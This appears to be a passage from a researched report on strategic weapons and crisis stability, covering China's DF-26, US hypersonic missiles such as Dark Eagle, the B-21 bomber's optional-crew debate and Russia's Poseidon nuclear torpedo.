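The DF-26 is the clearest case of a missile with both nuclear and conventional versions. Adams put the number of DF-26s at 550, after China added 50 in 2025. Most are probably conventional, because arming them all with nuclear warheads would use up nearly all of China's stockpile. The parade included a new conventional version, the DF-26D. American satellites can detect a DF-26 launch but not which type of warhead the missile carries.

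Smaller nuclear weapons would make the ambiguity worse. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, and considers the DF-26 accurate enough to deliver them. China might use such a weapon against an airfield or a port. These are also obvious targets for a conventional DF-26, so it would be hard to tell from the missile's destination whether its warhead was nuclear.

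China's H-6 bombers raise a similar problem. The H-6N can carry the JL-1, a nuclear ballistic missile, and other H-6s can carry the YJ-21. The Federation of American Scientists thinks Neixiang, in Henan province, was the first bomber base to receive the nuclear mission, so knowing where a bomber came from may help to distinguish H-6Ns from other H-6s. It would help less if China moved bombers between bases during a crisis.

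Kristensen (2026) thinks that China normally keeps most of its warheads away from their launchers, and estimates with considerable uncertainty that about 34 may be on missiles. This provides some reassurance, because foreign intelligence agencies might notice if China began moving many more warheads out of storage. But China might also move them as a precaution against an American attack. And if the United States struck DF-26 launchers to protect Guam, it could destroy some of the weapons that China was keeping for retaliation.

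A DF-27 fired at Alaska or Hawaii would be the most dangerous case, because Washington would have less than half an hour to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead. China and the United States have no regular channel for launch notices like the one Russia used before its first Oreshnik strike. Beijing did notify Washington before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it did not tell Japan or the Philippines.

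## American hypersonic missiles: Dark Eagle and its naval and air-launched counterparts

The United States began studying hypersonic gliders as weapons in the early 2000s, long before China fielded the DF-17, but an American general did not announce that a unit had one ready to use until November 2026. None of the American hypersonic missiles is known to have a nuclear version. That makes them harder to design, and it is unclear whether they could threaten Chinese or Russian nuclear forces without nuclear warheads.

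### From global to regional strike

The first American plans were for long-range gliders that could reach defended or hardened targets deep inside another country. Since the early 2000s, US Strategic Command, which is also responsible for the country's nuclear forces, has wanted a way to hit such targets early in a war without nuclear weapons, according to *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The HTV-2 glider dates from this period.

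The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon later put more money into shorter-range gliders for regional wars. *How US hypersonic missile program compares to Russia, China as deal struck* (Cook, 2026) quotes the British analyst William Freer as saying that the United States led the early design work but then made it a lower priority.

American spending has been uneven since. The Pentagon requested $6.9 billion for hypersonic weapons in fiscal year 2025 and $3.9 billion in 2026, but gave no total for 2027. Cook's figure of around $38 billion for 2027 is hard to reconcile with those requests. The money has gone to five main programmes.

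| Weapon | Service | Launched from | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Eagle | Army | Trailers towed by trucks | Glide vehicle | First battery fielded, according to the Army |
| Conventional Prompt Strike | Navy | Destroyers, later submarines | Glide vehicle, same missile as Dark Eagle | First flight from a ship planned for 2027 |
| ARRW | Air Force | Bombers | Glide vehicle | In production |
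| HACM | Air Force | Aircraft | Hypersonic cruise missile | In flight testing |
| HALO | Navy | Carrier aircraft | Anti-ship missile | Cancelled |

### Why a conventional glider has to be accurate

The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive's energy. A 100-kiloton nuclear warhead releases a million times as much energy as 100 kg of TNT, so its blast reaches about 100 times as far. If the nuclear warhead could wreck a radar from 2 km away, a conventional warhead with the energy of 100 kg of TNT would have to land within about 20 metres to do the same.

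The glider's speed makes up some of the difference. At 2.9 km/s, an object carries as much kinetic energy as its own weight in TNT. At Mach 5 it carries about a quarter as much, which still does a lot of damage, but only to what it hits. The Army and Navy glider has a "kinetic energy projectile" warhead, according to *Conventional Prompt Strike (CPS)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which is independent of the services that buy the weapons. The Navy has measured how air resistance slows the warhead's fragments. They can damage a radar or a truck even if the glider misses slightly, but they would probably do little to a concrete missile silo.

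### Dark Eagle's long road to the first battery

Dark Eagle, formally the Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, consists of a two-stage rocket and a glide body that the Army shares with the Navy. A battery has four launchers, each carrying two missiles, and a command vehicle.

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) gives Dark Eagle's reported range as 1,725 miles (about 2,780 km). According to TWZ's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge*, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who oversees the Army's missile programmes, has claimed 3,500 km and said the missile could hit mainland China from Guam or Moscow from London. The Chinese coast is about 3,000 km from Guam, so a missile launched there would fall short on the first figure and reach some way inland on the second.

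The first unit, at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, received its launchers and other ground equipment in 2021 and was supposed to get missiles in autumn 2023. Judson (2025), in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December*, reports that the Army aborted several tests that year because of problems at the range and problems starting up the missile. GAO also lists faults in missile production and in the launcher's fire control and software. The Army and Navy added to the delay by halting missile production until they had a successful test.

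A full flight test succeeded in Hawaii in 2024. That December, the Army and Navy fired a missile using the Army's launcher and command post for the first time. In April 2025 the Navy tested its own launch method, which uses compressed gas to eject the missile before the rocket ignites. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* records another flight in March 2026 but not its result.

The Army was repeatedly too optimistic about when the battery would be ready. In October 2025 Lozano expected all eight missiles by the end of December. The Army held a ceremony to activate the battery on 12 December. *Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon System Battery activates on Joint Base Lewis-McChord* (Sweitzer, 2025) described the activation as a significant advance, but the announcement did not mention that the missiles were not ready, as *U.S. Army confirms further delay to deployment of Dark Eagle* (Defence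 Industry Europe) points out. In March 2026 Lozano said the Army was "within a few weeks" of fully equipping the battery, according to *Army 'Very Close' to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

Fielding the first battery took about eight months. Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* reports that Lozano expects the second and third batteries to go faster. "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go," Lozano told Breaking Defense, in an interview that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) picked up on 25 November. Cook wrote on 27 October that the United States had no operational hypersonic weapons, which does not conflict with Lozano's statement because his came later.

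### What testers say

"Fully fielded" means that soldiers have the launchers and missiles, not that anyone has shown the weapon works in combat conditions. In its latest published assessment, *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, the test office DOT&E said it had too little data to judge whether Dark Eagle is effective, reliable enough for soldiers to use, or able to survive enemy action. It did not expect enough data until operational tests finish in early 2027.

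The biggest gap in testing is the warhead's effect on its target. Early flight and sled tests did not use realistic targets, so they gave no direct evidence of the damage the weapon would cause. DOT&E warns that until the Navy measures that damage, commanders may fire more missiles than they need or fail to destroy the target. The Army also had not tested the whole system against jamming, cyberattack and physical attack together.

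GAO is somewhat more positive. It reports that recent flights and simulations show the missile can meet its minimum requirements for range and accuracy, which are secret. But there have been few flights. The missile succeeded three times in a row in 2024 and 2025, and one that failed a third of the time would still have about a 30 per cent chance of doing that.

### Seventy million dollars a shot

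GAO estimates that each Dark Eagle missile costs $63 million to $71 million. Cook gives about $4 million for a Tomahawk, the Navy's subsonic cruise missile, so one Dark Eagle costs as much as about 17 Tomahawks. The first battery will cost about $2.7 billion, and its eight missiles account for about a fifth of that.

The factory is also slow. Lockheed Martin can finish at most six or seven missiles a year, while the programme needs 12 a year to keep production stable. One reason, according to GAO, is that the work instructions read like engineering specifications, although many of the workers have only recently left high school or vocational school. Another is that kits arrive with parts missing, so workers borrow from other kits and have sometimes had to take half-built missiles apart again.

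The Navy's cost estimate is based on 224 missiles, and the Army plans to buy 48. Building this combined total, minus the missiles the Army already has, would take about 22 years at 12 a year and about 40 years at the present rate.

### The Navy and Air Force missiles

Conventional Prompt Strike needs a large ship, because each missile is nearly four storeys tall. The Navy is fitting it to its three Zumwalt-class destroyers, stealthy ships originally designed to support troops ashore. That work is two years behind schedule. The Navy plans the first test flight from the USS *Zumwalt* in 2027 and wants the missile on Virginia-class submarines in the early 2030s. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, does not expect to complete its full evaluation of the missile until after fiscal year 2030.

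After a failed test in 2023, the Air Force moved to cancel its own glider, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW), and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one senior official called the missile "officially dead". The last few tests went better, and the Air Force asked for production money in its 2026 budget. On 26 October 2026 it announced a $694 million contract with Lockheed Martin, according to Harper (2026), in *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program*. It withheld the number of missiles and the delivery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate a unit price. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders ARRW Hypersonic Missile Into Production*, names the B-52 and B-1 bombers as carriers.

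The Air Force planned the first flight test of the scramjet-powered Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM) for early 2026, but the first publicly reported release, over an Australian range, came around the start of October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. Air Force tests new Mach 7 hypersonic cruise missile in Australia*. GAO had warned that the schedule had "effectively zero margin" and that the programme had already cut its planned test flights from seven to five. The Air Force still intends to buy operational missiles before those tests are finished, and repairing them could be expensive if the tests reveal a flaw.

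The Navy halted HALO, an anti-ship missile for carrier aircraft, because of its cost. Defense Daily's *Navy Freezes Hypersonic HALO Missile To Restructure Due To Cost, GAO Says* reported a pause while the Navy reworked the programme. Cook reports that the Navy dropped it in 2024.

### Who chooses the targets

Dark Eagle is meant to strike "theater and national strategic targets", according to DOT&E. Regional commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command, plan the missions and carry out the strikes in coordination with US Strategic Command. They follow the joint targeting cycle, in which military staffs set objectives, select and check targets, match weapons to them and assess the results. Combatant commanders are also in charge of launching the naval version.

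DOT&E does not say who would have to approve a strike on Chinese or Russian territory. A president would almost certainly want to make that decision personally, but no published rule requires this for these missiles, as one does for nuclear weapons.

Neither of DOT&E's assessments mentions AI. GAO's entries on the two programmes report trouble integrating Army and Navy software and fewer software deliveries for Dark Eagle than planned, but they don't describe any machine learning. Sandia has worked on AI to speed up mission planning, but nothing public shows that Dark Eagle's crews use AI to plan strikes or that the missile uses it in flight.

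### The case for them, and the threat to nuclear forces

The American case for these missiles is that they can hit targets that are well defended and likely to move. If a missile launcher 2,700 km away stops for an hour, a glider averaging 2.5 km/s could reach it in 18 minutes, while a Tomahawk flying at about 880 km/h would take three hours. Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official now at the Mitchell Institute, told Harper that ARRW would most likely be used against such "fleeting" targets, including missile launchers and command posts, and that it would help to deter a war in the Pacific. A conventional glider also gives a president a way to strike quickly without using a nuclear missile.

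American hypersonic missiles are meant for targets that include missile launchers and command posts, which worries China and Russia. GAO describes Dark Eagle as a weapon for use against "an adversary's long-range weapons". China's include the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Some analysts think China developed its own gliders partly because it feared American strikes on its nuclear arsenal.

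A disarming strike is far beyond the present American force. The Army has one battery of eight missiles, and China has about 550 DF-26s alone. China's silo field near Yumen, in the north-west, is about 5,500 km from Guam, which is beyond either estimate of Dark Eagle's range. The field is only about 2,600 km from South Korea, but a fragment warhead would be a poor weapon against silos. Dark Eagle hardly lowers America's F in the threshold for striking first, because nearly all of China's nuclear weapons would survive to retaliate.

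The objection is stronger for radars, communications sites and command posts. There are fewer of them, many are soft targets, and a handful of accurate missiles could do serious harm. A Chinese leader who expected to lose them in the first 20 minutes of a war would see more danger in waiting, which raises China's S. Submarines will make this worse in the 2030s, since they can launch from closer and from unexpected directions.

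The lack of a nuclear version reduces ambiguity about the warhead, but only if the other side identifies the missile and believes American statements about it. Early-warning satellites would first detect the launch of a large rocket. Russia's nuclear doctrine makes no exception for conventional ballistic missiles, so it offers little reassurance about how Moscow would interpret such a launch.

Dark Eagle may also invite attack. A battery carries more than half a billion dollars' worth of missiles on four trailers, and the factory would need more than a year to replace them. If China found the launchers on Guam during a crisis, it would have a strong reason to destroy them before they fired, and American commanders would have a strong reason to fire first. The Congressional Research Service says more generally that when both sides have weapons like these, each may believe it has to strike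 first and fast. Moving and hiding the launchers would ease the pressure to strike first, though Guam is only about 50 km long, which limits where they could go.

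## The B-21 bomber and the question of flying it without a crew

A Dark Eagle missile reaches its target within about 20 minutes, and there is no known way to call it back. A bomber takes hours and can turn round, so a president can send one towards an enemy before deciding whether to attack. The US Air Force has kept open the option of flying its new stealth bomber, the B-21 Raider, without a crew.

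### What is public

Northrop Grumman unveiled the B-21 in December 2022 and first flew it in November 2023. The Air Force wants it to get through air defences and deliver nuclear or conventional weapons. Cook (2026), in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone*, says the B-21's nuclear weapons are expected to be the B61-12 bomb and the Long Range Stand Off weapon (LRSO), a cruise missile due to replace an older one by late 2030.

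A second test aircraft reached Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2025. Testers refuelled a B-21 in the air in April 2026. In June, an operational tester, who judges whether an aircraft is useful in combat, flew alongside a developmental test pilot, according to Defence Blog's *Operational pilot flies B-21 Raider in historic first for U.S. testing* (2026). On 13 November the Air Force announced that a B-21 had released a weapon for the first time, which it described as conventional but did not name. Trevithick (2026), in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon*, calls going from that test to operational service within a year "an aggressive ask".

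| Feature | Public information in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wingspan | About 46 m |
| Crew | Two pilots |
| Test aircraft flying | Two of a planned six |
| Fleet | At least 100, with a new target due in 2027 |
| Average purchase cost | $692 million, in 2022 dollars |
| First delivery to a base | Ellsworth, South Dakota, in 2027 |
| Production rate | Classified |
| Payload | Less than the older B-2's, but no official figure |

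The wingspan figure comes from Szondy's *B-21 Raider stealth bomber aces major milestone* (2026). Many earlier estimates were too small, including the 40 metres in Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force to accelerate B-21 Raider production* (2026).

At the average price, 100 aircraft would cost about $69 billion in 2022 dollars, not counting development. Later aircraft may cost more. Northrop Grumman has agreed to price ceilings for 19 bombers beyond the first 21, and the average ceiling is higher than the average price of the first 21.

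In February 2026 the Air Force and Northrop Grumman agreed to spend $4.5 billion to raise annual B-21 production capacity by 25 per cent, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF increases B-21 Raider production capacity to deliver combat capability faster*. An unofficial estimate puts the earlier rate at about seven a year. If that is right, building 100 bombers would take about 11 years at the new rate instead of 14.

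### From "unmanned operations" to two pilots

The idea of an optional crew is older than the B-21. Rutherford reports in *Corley* that General John Corley, then head of Air Combat Command, expected an earlier bomber project to start with a crew and perhaps drop it in later versions. In September 2015, a report by the Pentagon's inspector general listed "capable of manned and unmanned operations" among the requirements for what became the B-21. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* quotes the phrase from a heavily redacted copy. Just before the unveiling in 2022, a source with direct knowledge of the programme told reporters that adding a pilotless mode was still an option. The U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet describes the aircraft as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations".

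That wording describes a design and does not commit the Air Force to anything. To fly the bomber without a crew, the Air Force would also need flight software, secure radio links, control stations and a long series of tests. Nothing public shows that it has funded or scheduled this work, and TWZ calls fully uncrewed flights "very aspirational".

In its latest official decision on the B-21's crew, on 9 July 2026, the Air Force chose two pilots and said it would retrain some weapon systems officers to fly the aircraft. In August 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, had recommended one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who would manage the sensors and weapons. The Air Force's announcement, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, cites "careful analysis of the B-21's advanced capabilities" but does not mention uncrewed flight. Trevithick (2026)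 writes in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* that it is unclear whether the Air Force might return to the one-pilot idea.

With an uncrewed bomber, the Air Force would not have to rescue a crew shot down deep inside enemy territory. But Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in Flying's *Air Force Backs Off Pairing B-21 Bomber With Combat Drone* that removing the crew from such a large aircraft saves little money. General Kowalski, an earlier head of Global Strike Command, doubted that AI and simulation were good enough to bring a half-billion-dollar aircraft home reliably, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Another retired general, Christopher Miller, argued in the magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits* that protecting aircrew was not a sufficient reason to remove them, and that the bomber would have to do something it could not do with people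 on board.

### What the software might do

An open systems architecture is a set of standard connections between an aircraft's parts, like the ports on a computer. Engineers can replace a radio or add a weapon without rewriting the rest of the software, and different companies can compete to supply the parts. Northrop Grumman says the B-21 will receive new technology through software upgrades and flexible hardware. An open architecture is not itself AI, but it would make AI easier to add later.

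Sensor fusion combines measurements from several instruments into one estimate. Suppose one sensor locates an enemy radar with a typical error of 3 km and another with an error of 4 km. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average has an error of

(3 × 4) ÷ √(3² + 4²) = 2.4 km,

which is better than either sensor alone. The calculation gives more weight to the better sensor and requires no machine learning, although learned software might help to recognise what kind of radar it is.

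Automated route planning software finds a path through air defences by dividing the map into small areas, estimating the risk of detection in each, and searching for the route with the lowest total risk. If a direct route passes two radars, each with a 10 per cent chance of detecting the bomber, the bomber has an 81 per cent chance of getting through undetected. A detour past three radars, each with a 3 per cent chance of detecting it, raises that to 91 per cent. Conventional search methods can also solve this problem.

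Air Force and Northrop Grumman statements emphasise open architecture, digital models and networking. The idea that the B-21 already has an AI "co-pilot" comes from journalists. In November 2025, TWZ argued that a one-pilot crew would make sense only with a great deal of automation, perhaps including AI that advises whether to attack, jam or avoid a threat. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* made much the same argument. The inference was fair at the time, but it lost its main support when the Air Force chose a crew of two pilots. Trevithick also points to AI co-pilots that American companies and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have developed for other aircraft, but these are not evidence that the B-21 has one.

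### Why bombers are useful in a crisis

Ellsworth is about 8,300 km from Moscow. A bomber flying at 880 km/h would need more than nine hours to get there, while a ballistic missile would take about 30 minutes. If the president sent bombers because of a false alarm, officials would have hours to find the mistake and order them home. A leader who feared an attack could therefore launch bombers that can be recalled, instead of having to choose between striking first and keeping them on the ground.

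Preparing bombers also sends a signal. The United States has not kept them on routine nuclear alert since 1991, so in a crisis crews would have to load nuclear weapons and ready the aircraft. Foreign satellites might detect this activity. The Air Force could disperse the bombers, as it did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it sent nuclear-armed aircraft to civilian airports. Dispersal raises the enemy's F, but it can look like preparation for war.

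The Air Force plans to station the B-21 at only three bases: Ellsworth, Whiteman in Missouri and Dyess in Texas. A few nuclear warheads could destroy most of the fleet on the ground, so a president would feel pressure to disperse it early.

Missiles are harder to use as a warning than bombers. The Atlantic Council's *Does the Long-Range Strike Bomber need nuclear capability* argues that an enemy would detect even one launch from an American silo almost immediately and might respond with nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *America’s New Stealth Jets Don’t Need Pilots* (2025) counters that missiles and cheaper drones can already do most of what new crewed aircraft would do. That is a strong argument about hitting targets, but a president cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch.

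### How stealth changes the signal

The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the energy the aircraft reflects. Suppose a radar detects an ordinary bomber 400 km away, about 27 minutes before it arrives. If stealth cuts the reflection by a factor of 10,000, the same radar detects it only 40 km away, less than three minutes before it arrives. A stealth bomber could therefore give less warning than an intercontinental missile, even though it flies more slowly, because satellites can detect the missile's launch.

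The B-21's actual performance figures are secret. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, said in 2022 that the most sophisticated air defences would "struggle to detect" it, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The bomber has not faced an enemy's air defences, so there is no combat evidence for his claim.

Even if Austin is right, 100 bombers would be poorly suited to disarming Russia or China. They would have to hit hundreds of targets at nearly the same time, because the first explosions would alert everyone else. Like Dark Eagle, they would raise the other side's S mainly by threatening a few command posts, or mobile missile launchers if the Air Force could find them.

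Stealth also makes recall less reassuring to the other side, because an enemy that could not track the bombers would not know they had turned back. The Air Force could announce a flight or land bombers at an allied base, and foreign satellites could still photograph the home bases. A visible flight is a better signal, but it gives up some of the surprise that makes the aircraft valuable.

### How cruise missiles shorten the time for recall

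A bomber with long-range cruise missiles does not have to enter defended airspace. The United States already uses the B-52 this way, because it is too easy to detect for dropping nuclear bombs over a well-defended country. The Federation of American Scientists' *B-52 Bomber No Longer Delivers Nuclear Gravity Bombs* reports that planners had apparently stopped assigning it those bombs by 2010.

Launching from a distance protects the crew but makes the irreversible decision come earlier. A B-21 on its way to Moscow with a missile that has a range of 2,400 km could fire it after less than seven hours. The missile would then fly for nearly three more hours, probably with no way to recall it, so the president would lose almost a third of the time available to reverse the decision.

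Kristensen's *LRSO* reports that William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official, called for the LRSO to be cancelled. They argued that cruise missiles are unusually destabilising because they can arrive without warning and come in both nuclear and conventional versions. Perry had overseen weapons research in the 1970s, when the Pentagon was developing the missile that the LRSO will replace. The B-21 has the same ambiguity, since an enemy that detected one could not tell whether it was carrying nuclear or conventional weapons.

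### Nuclear weapons with nobody on board

The best argument for removing the crew is that the bomber could stay in the air longer. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, put the longest B-2 missions at 40 hours and note that uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. If the flight to a patrol area takes nine hours each way, a 40-hour mission leaves 22 hours on patrol and an 80-hour mission leaves 62. Keeping one bomber there for a week would take about eight flights with a crew and three without. However, the drones that have flown for 80 hours were very different aircraft, and a heavy stealth bomber would need repeated refuelling to fly that long.

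Longer patrols could make a country less afraid of losing its bombers on the ground and give its leaders more time to send a signal. But Horowitz and colleagues think uncrewed nuclear aircraft would be dangerous. A ballistic missile has no crew either, but it is launched only after someone has decided to attack. An uncrewed bomber could carry nuclear weapons for days before anyone made that decision, and its owner would depend on radio links and onboard software to control it while it patrolled.

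Engineers could program an uncrewed B-21 to fly home if it loses contact, but this might not work. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, which gave Iran access to sensitive technology. Flying home would also weaken deterrence, because an enemy could turn back the whole force by jamming its communications. If the bomber instead continued to its target, a communications failure could start a nuclear war.

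Hackers could exploit the same links, or put malicious code into the software that ground crews use for maintenance. A crew on board might be able to disconnect the affected system. Cutting the radio links would close off one route for hackers, but commanders could no longer recall the aircraft. In the worst case, which Horowitz and colleagues consider less likely, a third country could take over a bomber and provoke a war between two others.

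Ordinary software faults are a more familiar danger. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line. The pilots improvised by following their tanker aircraft back, which an automated system might not have managed to do.

This argument rests largely on accidents with conventional aircraft, because no country is known to have put a nuclear-armed drone aircraft into service. Crews are not a complete safeguard. In 2007, a B-52 crew flew across the United States without knowing that six of the cruise missiles under its wing had nuclear warheads.

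Countries may also weigh the risks differently. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept more automation. In 2012 the commander of Russia's long-range aviation, Anatoly Zhikharev, said that Russia was considering a pilotless nuclear bomber, according to CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016). He was talking about the 2040s, so this is weak evidence of a real programme, but Russia is already developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater drone. In Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*, Scharre says that North Korea, Pakistan and India are in very different positions from the United States, and that countries unable to build advanced bombers might find nuclear drones attractive.

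### Keeping crews for nuclear missions

The Air Force could avoid most of these dangers by flying the B-21 without a crew only when it carries conventional weapons. American officers have long leaned this way. General Robin Rand, then head of Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that the Air Force planned to fly the B-21 with a crew and that "I like the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Dave Deptula, speaking before the B-21 programme began, said of a pilotless nuclear bomber, "We could do it, [but] why would you?" Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons would not settle whether a nuclear-armed B-21 needs a crew, because it mainly covers who selects targets, and a person could do that remotely.

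Keeping crews for nuclear missions would leave a person with the weapons but give up the longer nuclear patrols that were the best reason for removing the crew. It would do less to reassure other countries, because an uncrewed B-21 with conventional bombs would look the same from the ground as a crewed one with nuclear bombs. If an uncrewed B-21 lost contact and strayed into Russia, Moscow would not know which of the two it was.

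Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft might be less likely to cause escalation, though. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it had made a big difference that nobody was on board. But leaders who expect such restraint may be more willing to send uncrewed aircraft close to an enemy, or to shoot them down.

A physical change to the aircraft would be more convincing than a promise about crews. The United States modified its B-1 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could check the work under arms control treaties. The United States could do the same to any B-21s it wanted to fly uncrewed, but Russia has had no treaty right to inspect them since New START expired in February 2026.

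## Russia's Poseidon nuclear drone

No country has openly put nuclear weapons on a drone aircraft, but Russia is building Poseidon, an underwater nuclear drone formerly called Status-6. It is a torpedo roughly twice as long as a city bus, powered by a small nuclear reactor and designed to carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy's coast. The trip from Russian waters to the United States would take days, and Moscow might be unable to contact it for most of that time.

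### From a television leak to sea trials

*Poseidon* (Lemmer, 2022) describes two Soviet forerunners of the drone. The T-15 was a battery-powered torpedo that would have attacked American naval bases with a nuclear warhead, but the Soviet navy never deployed it. In the 1960s, the physicist Andrei Sakharov suggested a nuclear-powered torpedo, but naval leaders rejected it.

Poseidon became public in November 2015, when Russian television showed a page from a briefing book during a meeting between Putin and defence industry representatives. The page called it an "autonomous underwater vehicle", according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025).

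Many commentators wondered whether the leak was deliberate and the weapon a bluff. Sutton, in *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, gives a good reason to think the weapon is real. In 2007 Russia launched the Sarov, a test submarine with a forward-facing hangar about 24 metres long. Russia had begun building the Sarov when it had little money for submarines and more urgent uses for that money, and a giant torpedo is the best explanation for the hangar. The Pentagon also listed Status-6 among Russia's nuclear delivery systems in February 2018, a month before Putin announced it.

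In that announcement, Putin said tests of the power unit had "enabled us to begin developing a new type of strategic weapon", according to Pulse Nigeria. By this account, Russia had a power unit in 2018 but not yet a weapon. Lemmer cites an American intelligence assessment that there had been at least 11 tests and that Poseidon was expected to enter service in 2027.

Poseidon's first operational carrier is the Belgorod, the world's longest submarine at 184 metres. Russia began building the Belgorod in 1992 to carry cruise missiles, stopped work several times and later redesigned it for special missions. It entered service in 2022. Lemmer and TWZ say it can carry six Poseidons, but The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) says it has only four launch tubes. In January 2023 the state news agency TASS reported that the Belgorod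 had launched mock-ups of the Poseidon. Days later it reported that Russia had made the first batch of real ones. TWZ thinks the mock-up launches probably tested only whether the torpedo left its tube properly.

The most important test claim came on 29 October 2025, when Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon the day before and that the torpedo had then started its reactor and run on it for "a certain amount of time". He gave no distance, speed or duration. TWZ found no independent verification and few of the ship and aircraft movements that might be expected around such a test. The best outside clue was a group of six unidentified ships off Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago that Russia uses for weapons tests. Their position, well away from civilian routes, is consistent with a test but doesn't show whether the reactor ran.

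Four days after the claimed test, Russia launched the Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed for Poseidon from the start. *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (Barton and Plunkett, 2025) reports that the defence ministry said only that it would use "robotic systems of various types" and released pictures showing just the stern. Outsiders used commercial satellite images to measure the hull at about 136 metres, but a tarpaulin covered the bow. The images therefore confirm that the submarine exists, but not reports that it can carry six Poseidons. TWZ's *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025) adds that the hull reportedly comes from the Borei class of ballistic missile submarines, which should make the Khabarovsk quieter than many other Russian boats.

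The Khabarovsk first went to sea on 16 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited in the Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. The newspaper found no official announcement. The Insider published a social media photograph of the submarine in the White Sea, dated 17 August. The Insider expects the Khabarovsk to join the Pacific Fleet in Kamchatka, possibly in 2027. The Barents Observer says Russia began building a second submarine of this class, the Orenburg, in 2025.

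Poseidon was not yet on duty in the summer of 2026. On 26 July, Putin said it was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, Vesti reported. The navy's commander, Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, said the same day the fleet had a Poseidon carrier, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *DE* (2026). He almost certainly meant the Belgorod. The Insider wrote in August that no one had confirmed a finished, deployable weapon.

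### Size, speed and warhead

| Feature | Reported figures | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 to 25 m | About 24 m would fit the Sarov's hangar |
| Diameter | 1.5 to 2 m | Plausible |
| Weight | 110 tons | Does not fit the reported dimensions |
| Speed | 70 to 100 knots | 70 is more likely |
| Depth | Up to 1,000 m | Unconfirmed |
| Range | 10,000 km or more | Plausible if the reactor works |
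| Warhead | 2 to 100 megatons, with one claim of 200 | About 2 is most likely |

TWZ reports a length of 20 metres, a diameter of about 1.8 metres and a weight of 110 tons. A cylinder of that size displaces only about 52 tonnes of seawater, so a torpedo this heavy would sink. Even a cylinder with Lemmer's largest dimensions, 25 by 2 metres, would displace only about 80 tonnes. At least one of the published figures must be wrong.

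Poseidon's speed is also uncertain. The power needed to move through water rises roughly with the cube of speed, so 100 knots would take almost three times as much power as 70. Some reports suggested that Poseidon reduces drag by travelling inside a gas bubble, as Russia's 200-knot Shkval torpedo does. Sutton rejects this because such torpedoes need a rocket. Poseidon's reactor boils water to drive a steam turbine, much as a nuclear submarine's does, according to Naval News' *Russia’s New ‘Poseidon’ Super-Weapon*.

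Even at 70 knots, Poseidon would be very hard to stop. Ordinary torpedoes travel at about 50 knots, so one fired from behind would fall about 600 metres further back every minute. A defender would have to get ahead of Poseidon and hit it at great depth. But Poseidon probably couldn't outrun torpedoes and hide from them at the same time. It would make a lot of noise at 70 knots, and an ordinary torpedo could catch it at a quieter 30 knots.

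The claim of a 100-megaton warhead spread after the 2015 leak. Sutton says that analysts compared the weapon with the T-15, while Russian media described a 100-megaton bomb with a cobalt casing. In 2018 TASS reported a yield of two megatons, which Lemmer says most experts consider the most realistic figure. That is about 130 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Most modern strategic warheads are well below one megaton, although Sutton calls two megatons very small for a modern weapon. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so the blast from a 100-megaton warhead would reach less than four times as far as that from a two-megaton one.

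### The "radioactive tsunami"

On Russian state television, the presenter Dmitry Kiselyov claimed that a Poseidon exploding near Britain would raise a wave up to 500 metres high, 19FortyFive reports. The energy of a wave, for each square metre of sea surface, is roughly

ρ × g × H² ÷ 8,

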